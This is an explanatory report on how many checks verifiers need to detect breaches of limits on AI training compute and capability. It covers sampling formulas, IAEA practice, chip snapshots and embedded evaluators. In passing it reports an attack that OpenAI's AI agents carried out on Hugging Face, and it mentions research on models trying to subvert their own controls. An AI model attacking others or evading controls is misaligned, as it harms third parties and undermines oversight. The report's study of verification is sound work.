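# The detection probability and number of checks needed to verify limits on AI training and capability

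## What is being verified, and what can go wrong

Verifying limits on artificial intelligence (AI) means checking whether a developer or a state keeps to a rule about how large or how capable an AI model may be. The verifier is the body that checks, such as a regulator, an international agency or a rival government. The inspected party is the developer or state that the rule binds. A check is any single act that may reveal a violation, such as a visit to a data centre, a replay of part of a training run or a test of a finished model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification broadly, as one party being able to attest to the actions of another. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, assume a more hostile setting, in which the inspected party is actively hiding something. They want the verifier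 to find it reliably, and before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

Any single check can miss a violation, so a verifier has to make several. Suppose each check has a probability of 0.2 of revealing an existing violation, and the verifier accepts at most a 5% chance that all of them miss it. It then needs 14 checks, provided that they succeed or fail independently (own arithmetic). In real inspections, checks are seldom independent, and there are other problems too.

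### Two kinds of limit

A training limit, written H, caps the computation a developer may use to train one model, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has published a draft treaty with such a cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The draft bans training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The cap is strict enough that some existing models exceed it. By the draft's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit to train and gpt-oss-120B about five times.

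An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as the unit of computing capacity, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, while 16 need about five years (own arithmetic). This helps explain why the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities.

A capability limit caps what the model can do, whatever its training cost. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, contains a rule of this kind. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Before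 an inspector can apply that wording, somebody must turn it into a testable capability limit by setting the highest permitted score on agreed tests.

Limits on training and limits on capability call for different evidence. Computation leaves physical traces because it needs chips, buildings and electricity, and according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" for a training limit. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the register (perhaps by re-running some of the declared work), and the data centre then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. For a capability limit, the verifier must establish that it is testing the right model,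 that neither side can tamper with the test or steal from it, and that the test measures what it should. Scher and Thiergart regard the last of these as the weak point, since the science of evaluating models is still young.

Complying with a limit on training compute is weak evidence of complying with a limit on capability, and vice versa. Training methods improve, so a run of 10^24 FLOP a few years from now will probably yield a more capable model than a run of the same size today. Scher and colleagues also restrict research in their treaty for this reason.

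### Thresholds in law and caps in proposals

Several laws already contain compute thresholds, but none of them caps training. A developer above the threshold may train as large a model as it likes if it performs duties such as assessing risks, publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What follows above it | Status at the start of December 2026 |
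|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties for models presumed to carry "systemic risk" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties of transparency and incident reporting | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties | Applies from January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (House bill) | 10^25 | A pause on development until a new department has set rules | In committee |
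| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Prohibition | Proposal only |

Under the first three, a violation is typically a missing report or a false statement. A regulator would need much the same checks as for a training limit in one case, when a developer understates its computation to stay below the threshold.

The American bill would go further than a pause. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need government authorisation to develop advanced models, and that the new department would inspect powerful models before release. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that laboratories would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but Lau, Frame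 and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged it still unclear what form their AI policy would take. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one after the first days of January 2027.

The closest thing to a working verifier so far is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that it was starting with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access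 in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that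 no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the terms as both sides describe them, because an ordinary employee does not need clearance to talk to a colleague.

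Neither programme verifies a limit, since neither company is under one, and the evaluators do not work in the adversarial setting that a limit would create. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels of assurance, places the best current practice at the lowest, and describes the top two as not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out material deception by the company. A verifier of a training limit would want assurance close to that level, because a developer that has broken the limit has a strong reason to deceive.

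### Three numbers that go by the name of failure rate

People use "failure rate" for at least three things. One is the probability that an existing violation goes undetected, which the verifier caps at a tolerance β. Another is the false-alarm rate α, the probability that a single check flags a compliant party. A third is the share of items open to inspection, such as chips or log files, that carry traces of a violation.

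Suppose a data centre has 1,000 job records, each describing one task that ran on its chips, and one visit by the verifier counts as one check. In case A, a forbidden run has left traces in 10 of the records. The verifier opens 22 at random, always recognises a trace, and never mistakes a clean record for a bad one. There is about an 80% chance that none of the 10 is among the 22, in which case the visit misses the violation. In case B, the run has left traces in half of the records, and the same visit almost never misses it. In case C, the traces are again in 10 records, but software reads all 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It catches every violator but also flags practically every honest data centre, with about ten wrong flags each.

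| Case | Share of records with traces | Probability of missing the violation | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 22 records opened, few traces | 1% | 80% | 0 |
| B: 22 records opened, many traces | 50% | below one in a million | 0 |
| C: all records read by error-prone software | 1% | 0 | above 99.99% |

All the figures in the table are this report's own calculations. Case A could also be where the running example comes from, since a visit with an 80% chance of missing has a detection rate of 0.2.

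A forbidden training run is hard to detect when only 1% of the items a verifier could check contain evidence of it, whereas a 1% defect rate is good news for a factory manager. False alarms are also harmful because following up on each one takes inspectors' time, and a verifier that accuses honest parties often enough will lose their cooperation.

Neither the detection probability nor the false-alarm probability is the chance that a flagged party has cheated. If one party in a hundred cheats, and a check catches every cheat but also flags 5% of those who comply, then about five in six flagged parties have done nothing wrong (own arithmetic).

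### Why the verifier cannot simply check more

If staff and money were unlimited, a verifier could make up for a low detection rate by repeating checks. Staff is the most obvious constraint. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the largest AI companies now depend on a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, for outside scrutiny. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that commits six people to OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert their own controls, which does not involve counting FLOP. Funding is also unsettled. In the CNBC report, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for the evaluators' work and what business model could support it.

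Wasil and colleagues expect states to resist on-site inspections as intrusions on their privacy and sovereignty. How much intrusion states will tolerate depends on how much they distrust each other and fear AI. Negotiators can write that limit into the agreement as a fixed number of visits, as some arms-control treaties do.

The constraint most particular to AI is the harm that the inspected party suffers when a check exposes its secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the two basic fears: states worry that rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies worry that competitors will learn the insights behind their lead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or capacity of computing equipment may reveal other strategic information, and Scher and colleagues list leaks through verification among the drawbacks of their own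 treaty.

Embedded evaluators have already faced this problem. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. When Anthropic explains why it cannot publish everything, it gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive information, but a verifier of a training limit needs to know how much compute was used.

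The verifier also has secrets to protect. Harack points out that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a developer who knows the test in advance can train its model to pass. Once the developer knows a test, every later check that uses the same material is less useful, so the verifier can run out of tests.

Technology may allow more checks by reducing what each one exposes. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, lets two parties run code they have both inspected on data each keeps private, revealing only the result. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange. If confidential computing worked against every opponent, an extra check would expose almost nothing and the number of checks, n, could rise considerably. Harack doubts that current versions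 would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China, and proposes a neutral, jointly guarded data centre for the most sensitive work. Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree about whether hardware can be built to prove what a chip has computed. Their views range from it taking two years and tens of millions of dollars to it being totally impossible.

### The quantities that decide the answer

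A verifier with a limited budget must reach an overall detection probability D of at least 1 − β, where D is the chance that at least one check reveals an existing violation. D depends on the number of checks n and the detection rate per check d, and how fast it grows with n depends on whether the checks fail for separate reasons. For example, fourteen inspectors who all rely on the same falsified register are little more likely to detect a violation than one inspector.

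Some violations happen where ordinary checks can't detect them. Wasil and colleagues mention data centres that are underground or disguised as other facilities that use a lot of power. The leakage λ is the probability that a violation takes place out of reach of ordinary checks, and more visits to declared sites do not reduce it.

The inspected party weighs the gain G from an undetected violation against the penalty F for a detected one. Under the American bill, F could include up to 20 years in prison for some individuals. A heavy, credible penalty may deter the party at a detection probability that would otherwise be too low.

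Finally, a violation has to be found in time. The response window w is the period after a violation begins in which finding it still allows an effective response. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) illustrates this with the attack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. At the time, outside evaluators usually tested the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the attack arose much earlier in development, so even a perfect test of the final checkpoint would have come too late.

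## How many independent checks a given tolerance requires

Suppose an inspected party is breaking a limit and a verifier makes n checks, each with detection rate d. A single check misses the violation with probability 1 − d. When the checks are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, these probabilities multiply. Two checks both miss with probability (1 − d)^2, and all n miss with probability (1 − d)^n. The overall detection probability is what remains:

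D = 1 − (1 − d)^n

The verifier needs (1 − d)^n to be at most β. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − d) ≤ ln β. Since ln(1 − d) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − d)

A verifier cannot make a fraction of a check, so it rounds the result up. If a treaty or a budget fixes n in advance, the same condition gives the lowest detection rate that will do:

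d ≥ 1 − β^(1/n)

In the running example, d is 0.2 and β is 5%. Dividing ln 0.05 (−2.996) by ln 0.8 (−0.223) gives 13.4, so 14 checks are needed. The chance of missing the violation is 5.5% with 13 checks and 4.4% with 14 (own arithmetic).

The table shows the detection rate that each check needs when the number of checks is fixed (own arithmetic).

| Number of checks | β = 10% | β = 5% | β = 1% |
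|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

A stricter tolerance adds fairly few checks. At a detection rate of 0.2 per check, a verifier needs 11 checks for a tolerance of 10%, 14 for 5% and 21 for 1%. The number rises much faster as the detection rate falls. For a small detection rate d, a 5% tolerance requires about 3/d checks, so halving d roughly doubles the number. The verifier needs 29 checks at a rate of 0.1, 59 at 0.05 and 299 at 0.01 (own arithmetic).

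Knowing d also matters a great deal. If the verifier plans for a d of 0.2 but the true value is 0.1, its 14 checks will all miss the violation 23% of the time, more than four times the tolerance (own arithmetic). Before adding more checks, a verifier would do well to estimate d, for example by planting violations and counting how many its inspectors find.

### What counts towards n and d

Checks with different detection rates can be combined. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of whether Sweden, Finland and Norway are free of a parasitic tapeworm, multiplies the probabilities that surveys of different animals miss the parasite, then subtracts the product from one to get the overall probability of detection. By the same rule, one check with a detection rate of 0.5 is about as likely to detect a violation as three checks with a rate of 0.2 each, which have a combined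 rate of 0.49 (own arithmetic).

The detection probability d must include both the chance that an inspector notices a violation and the chance that the inspector reports it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, multiplies the chance of catching a fault by a factor for the quality of the evidence and by the chance that the auditor reports what it caught. The protocol sets the chance of reporting at 0.6, 0.9 or 1, depending on how independent the auditor is, and at 0 for a party that reviews itself. These values are assumptions of the model. In the running example, if inspectors notice a violation with probability 0.2 and report it with probability 0.6, d falls to 0.12 and the verifier needs 24 checks instead of 14 (own arithmetic).

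Only checks that could reveal the violation count towards n. A developer might hide a forbidden run by falsifying its job records or by using chips it has declared idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a rational violator takes the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the regime detects violations about as well as its weakest part does. If inspectors make seven checks of the records and seven of the idle chips, only seven of the fourteen can expose a run hidden by either route, and all seven miss it 21% of the time (own arithmetic). Keeping the chance of a miss to 5% on both routes takes 28 checks, 14 for each, unless some checks cover both.

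### The formula in use

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) compared the bound with measurements on neural networks of at most 500,000 parameters. Their forger trains a network for only part of the run and submits made-up checkpoints for the rest. The verifier picks ten short segments at random, re-runs each from its starting checkpoint, and checks whether it reaches the submitted endpoint. If the forger skipped a tenth of the run, each re-run segment has a 0.1 probability of exposing the forgery.

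| Share of the run skipped | Forgeries that should pass, at most | Forgeries that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The ranges cover three kinds of network. The 49% pass rate, well above the bound, comes from an image classifier on which 22 of 45 forgeries passed. Nguyen and colleagues traced all 22. In 21 of them, by chance, none of the ten segments the verifier drew fell in the skipped part. In the other, the verifier drew a segment containing forged work, but the forger had computed 35 of its 50 steps, and the result was close enough to pass. Because re-running a segment does not always expose a forgery, d was slightly below the share skipped.

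For 95% detection of runs with a tenth skipped, they calculate that the verifier needs 29 segments. A similar scheme, in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), checks blocks of a fine-tuning record. If an adversary has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client inspects ten, it detects the tampering with a probability of about 65%, which is the same 0.9^10 subtracted from one. (With a finite stock of segments or blocks, drawing without repetition does slightly better than the formula.)

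All this holds only if the forger cannot predict the draws. SciCheck divides a run into epochs, which are passes through the training data, and the forger commits to its checkpoints at the end of each. If the verifier reveals each epoch's draws immediately, a forger who has seen all ten knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The verifier therefore has to keep the draws hidden until the forger has committed to the whole run.

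Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply the same formula to audits of whether staff understand their work in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They worry that AI now writes so much of the code at the leading laboratories that the staff responsible no longer understand it. In their proposal, independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they understand it. The table below gives the number of audits needed to find at least one failure.

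| Chance of finding a failure | If 5% of the work would fail | If 10% would fail | If 25% would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 45 | 22 | 9 |
| 99% | 90 | 44 | 17 |

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits per quarter find at least one failure with 99% probability. Sixteen audits fall just short, at 98.998% (own arithmetic). Bodkin and colleagues call 17 a modest budget, and it is modest for the problem they mainly have in mind, a general loss of understanding across a company. If 5% of the work were bad, however, 17 audits would find a failure only 58% of the time (own arithmetic). At such low rates, Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to look for warning signs, such as a drop in human review comments, instead of relying on chance.

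The table rests on two stated assumptions: auditors select work at random, and failures are independent of each other. The second is doubtful within a team, since people who have stopped reading one piece of AI-written code have probably stopped reading the next. The table's figures also depend on auditors recognising every failure. If they recognised four in five, a 25% failure rate would give each audit a 0.2 probability of detecting a failure, and 99% detection would take 21 audits (own arithmetic). Nobody has yet measured the recognition rate, because no laboratory has tried the audits. Under the proposal, staff would get too little notice to cram, which is meant to keep the rate high.

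The 99% is the chance of finding some failure in the company, which is enough to justify a closer look. The chance of auditing one particular piece of work is much lower. If a company completes 500 pieces of work in a quarter and the auditors pick 17 at random, each piece has a 3.4% chance of being audited (own arithmetic). This matters for verifying a training limit because a single forbidden training run might be one of the 500.

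### What a clean record shows

Most checks of a compliant party find nothing, and so do many checks of a violator, so a clean record can only limit how common violations might be. If a share p of items, such as job records, carry traces of a violation, an inspector who draws n items at random and recognises every trace will find nothing with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

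Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. The rule says that if n records show no events, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate is about 3/n. With 300 clean records, the limit is 1%. With only 14, the rule gives 21%, while the exact limit is 19% (own arithmetic). An inspector who recognises only half of the traces has to double the limit, to about 6/n.

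The limit is a ceiling on the rate and should not serve as an estimate of it. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. A rate below the ceiling can still matter, because the whole violation of a training limit could lie in 1% of the records. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), an audit protocol for AI research agents, requires 90 repeated runs without a certain event to conclude with 99% confidence that the event's rate is below 5%. The audits used 96 runs, but an event with a true rate of 1% would still have a 38% chance of not appearing in any of them.

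Even a tight ceiling does not answer the question a government will ask, which is how likely it is that the other side is cheating. *Invasive species eradication*, on how to decide that an unwanted species is gone, makes the same distinction: the probability of detecting the species if it is present measures the search effort, and does not by itself indicate success. Getting from one to the other takes Bayes' theorem and a prior, the probability of a violation that the verifier would have stated before checking. If the prior is π and the checks raise no false alarms, then after n clean checks

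P(violation) = π(1 − d)^n / [π(1 − d)^n + (1 − π)]

The numerator is the chance that the party cheats and every check misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the party complies. With 14 clean checks at a detection rate of 0.2, the result depends heavily on the prior probability of cheating (own arithmetic).

| Probability of violation before the checks | After 14 clean checks |
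|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 28% |

A verifier that starts out 90% sure that a party is cheating needs 24 clean checks to bring its suspicion below 5%. False alarms change these figures only a little. If each check wrongly flags a compliant party 1% of the time, compliant parties are also slightly less likely to have a clean record, and the 4.2% rises to 4.8% (own arithmetic).

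*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when nothing has been found, supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and "conservative" 95% limits can backfire when used in a later decision. It recommends putting all the available information into the prior and being candid about it. That approach is sound for a single decision-maker but hard to apply between rival states. The inspected state will propose a prior probability of a violation near zero, its rival will propose one near certainty, and they will still disagree widely after seeing the same clean record. A required detection probability is easier to write into a treaty because both sides can calculate it without agreeing on how trustworthy either of them is.

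The chance of catching a violator and the confidence gained from finding nothing can both be low for the same inspection. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, studies inspections for nuclear weapons hidden among the 7,852 satellites of the Starlink network. Suppose inspectors examine a random tenth of the satellites and recognise a warhead 90% of the time. Each warhead then has a 9% chance of being found, and a violator who hides five has a 37% chance of being caught. If the inspectors find nothing, and they considered every number of warheads equally likely beforehand, they can be only 43% sure that there are no more than five. Huber thinks a 37% chance of being caught may be enough to deter a violator, even though 43% confidence is weak reassurance for everyone else.

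In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) estimated how confident Australia could be that it was free of polio, starting from a prior of 50%. If infection, when present, affected at least one person in 100,000, a month of surveillance had an 8.2% chance of detecting it, and five years without a detection raised confidence to 96.9%. If it affected at least one person in a million, the monthly chance was 0.9%, and the same five years raised confidence only to 56.5%. A verifier of AI limits must similarly choose the smallest violation that its checks must be able to find.

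More years of surveillance would not have helped much in the first case. Travellers can bring polio in at any time, and Watkins and colleagues estimate the chance at 0.28% a month. They calculate that confidence stops rising at 96.9%, where each month's clean result only offsets that month's new risk. Better checks raise this ceiling. If doctors had reported cases and taken samples at the rates the World Health Organization recommends, five clean years would have given 99.4% confidence.

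The same would happen to a verifier that makes one check a month with a detection rate of 0.2. If a compliant developer has a 1% chance of starting a lasting violation in any month, the probability that a violation is under way never falls below about 4%, however many checks in a row find nothing (own arithmetic).

### Several inspected parties

A treaty or national law will usually bind more than one developer. Let K be the number of inspected parties and ε the highest acceptable chance that at least one violation among them goes undetected. If all K parties cheat, which is the worst case, the chance that at least one escapes detection is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. It is therefore enough to limit each party's chance of escaping to ε/K. This step does not require the parties to behave independently, but the checks on each party must still be independent for the bound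 on n to apply.

The table below shows how many checks are required when ε is 5% and the detection rate is 0.2. The figures are this report's own calculations, and the last column assumes that the parties' results are independent.

| Parties | Tolerance for each | Checks for each | Checks in total | Chance that at least one violator escapes with only 14 checks each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14 | 14 | 4% |
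| 5 | 1% | 21 | 105 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 24 | 240 | 36% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 27 | 540 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 35 | 3,500 | 99% |

For ten parties, the correction raises the total to 240 checks, from the 140 a verifier would make if it treated each party separately. Doubling the number of parties adds about three checks per party, so the total more than doubles.

Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on how many parties might cheat at once. If at most one of the ten would, 14 checks on each are enough, because a single violation goes undetected with a probability of 4.4%. The same is roughly true if each party independently has a 10% chance of cheating, since the chance that at least one cheats undetected is then 4.3% (own arithmetic). The full correction makes sense when violations are likely to occur together, for instance if one developer's breach would lead the others to abandon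 the limit.

More checks also bring more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a compliant party 1% of the time, there is a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in 14 checks of one honest developer, and a 91% chance in 240 checks of ten honest developers (own arithmetic). *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* calls for auditors to report their rate of false flags alongside their detection rate. In Huber's satellite scheme, inspectors take a second, closer look at anything flagged. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the whole Starlink network would produce at most about ten such cases, which the proposed fleets could handle. An AI verifier could also recheck flagged cases if the treaty allows second visits and doesn't count them against the fixed number of inspections.

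## How many chips must be inspected to catch a training run

The bound for independent checks assumes that the same item can be drawn more than once. An inspector checking a fixed stock of items, such as the chips in a data centre, has no reason to examine any of them twice. Setting aside each clean chip makes the next one slightly more likely to contain traces of a training run, so the inspector needs fewer checks.

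### Drawing from a fixed stock

Let N be the number of items in the stock and M the number that carry traces of the violation. The inspector draws n items at random. In the two formulas below, d is only the chance that the inspector recognises the traces in an item that carries them.

Consider one item with traces. The inspector draws it with probability n/N and recognises the traces with probability d, so it escapes with probability 1 − dn/N. All M of them escape with a probability of about (1 − dn/N)^M. Setting this equal to the tolerance β and solving for n gives

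n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/M)) / d

In the data centre with 1,000 job records, 10 of which carry traces of a forbidden run, an inspector who recognises every trace has to open 259 records, by the fixed-stock formula, to have at most a 5% chance of missing the run. The formula for independent checks gives 299, and an exact count gives 258 (own arithmetic). Both formulas err on the safe side, so the verifier can use whichever gives the smaller number. The fixed-stock formula does so when there are fewer items with traces than checks, and the independent one when there are more.

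The inspector cannot examine more than N items. If the inspector examines all of them, each item with traces still escapes with probability 1 − d, which puts a ceiling on the overall detection probability:

D ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^M

If inspectors recognize a violation in 20% of the records that contain traces of it, and 10 of the 1,000 records contain traces, opening all 1,000 catches the violation only 89% of the time. For a 95% chance, at least 14 of the records must contain traces, by the same calculation that gives 14 checks in the running example (own arithmetic). Reading the same records again helps only if the second reading can reveal what the first missed.

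### How the IAEA sets its sample sizes

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, plans inspections with the fixed-stock formula. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) derives M from the smallest theft worth catching, a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount from which somebody could make a nuclear explosive, and for plutonium it is 8 kg. Dividing that amount by the average content of an item gives M, the smallest number of items that a thief would have to empty.

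If a store holds 150 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, M is 8. The table shows how many containers inspectors would have to measure at the agency's three common verification levels, with 95% added for comparison (own arithmetic).

| Verification level | Intended detection probability | Containers measured, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 5 |
| Medium | 50% | 13 |
| High | 90% | 38 |
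| Not an IAEA level | 95% | 47 |

Even the high level is less strict than the 5% tolerance of the running example. The probability that inspectors achieve can be lower still, because the formula assumes that they recognise every tampered container they measure. A thief can exploit this by taking a little from many containers. Eight emptied containers would be easy to spot, but if the thief took 80 g from each of 100 instead, only precise measurements would reveal the loss. The agency therefore divides its sample among methods of different precision and makes only a small number of the most precise measurements.

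The formula is a good approximation. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, an exact calculation gives a sample size that is the same or at most three items smaller in every case that matters for safeguards.

The agency's advisory group on safeguards first proposed its numerical goals in 1977, with values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, both the group and the agency treated these values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. The agency now draws up a separate plan for each state, which can set a different target for each route to a weapon.

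The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A training limit has no physical reference quantity like the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, so negotiators would have to choose H by judging what models of a given size can do.

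### Random snapshots on every chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies sampling to AI chips. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks like any other, so the scheme first makes each chip keep a record of its work. Firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, would interrupt it at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights then in its memory. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model's weights are spread over many chips. The owner would keep the copy, and the firmware would store a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, where the owner cannot alter it.

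The snapshots must be taken at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. The hash reveals almost nothing about the model, but it commits the owner to the weights in the snapshot. When the verifier later asks what the chip was doing, the owner must produce weights that match the hash and a record of the training run that led to them. The verifier then tests that record.

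Chips could report their hashes over a network, but Shavit does not expect this to stop a state, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from an inspector, so the verifier also examines a random sample by hand. The inspector checks the serial number against the register of chips, reads the stored hashes, and looks for signs of tampering. Owners who do not want inspectors in their data centres could send the chips to a neutral site.

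One chip with a snapshot from the forbidden part of a training run is enough to expose the run, provided that the test of the training record works. The verifier therefore needs to inspect enough chips to find one with such a snapshot.

### Shavit's formula term by term

Shavit calculates the number of chips, s, that the verifier must inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

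| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's examples |
|---|---|---|
| p | Required probability of detection, equal to 1 − β | 0.9 |
| H | Training limit in FLOP | Varies |
| a | FLOP that one chip performs per day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100 at full speed) |
| T | Length of the run in days | 30 |
| C | Number of chips that the sample is drawn from | Varies |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
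| T_m | Length of the monitoring period in days | 30 |

A chip performs aT operations during the run, so the violator needs H/(aT) chips. Dividing this number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The factor 1 − e^(−f × T_m) is the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day monitoring period, this chance is 95%. Multiplying the two chances gives the detection rate per check, and the large fraction is the bound for independent checks at that rate. The last factor, T_m/T, divides the inspections among the run's monitoring periods.

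More frequent snapshots would help little, since they could only raise the share of participating chips with a snapshot after a month from 95% to 100%. At one snapshot per hundred days, that share would fall to 26%, and the verifier would need almost four times as many inspections (own arithmetic). Each snapshot briefly pauses the chip, and possibly the rest of the run, so Shavit wants the lowest frequency that still gives most of the chips a snapshot.

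The table below shows his results for the number of chips that must be inspected per year for a 90% chance of detection. GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM are language models from 2020 to 2022, and the other rows are projections for larger models.

| Size of run to be caught | FLOP | Owner has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
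| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^28 | – | – | 58 |

The blank cells mark runs that the owner could not finish within a year. In the other cells, the number of inspections is proportional to the stock of chips and inversely proportional to the size of the run.

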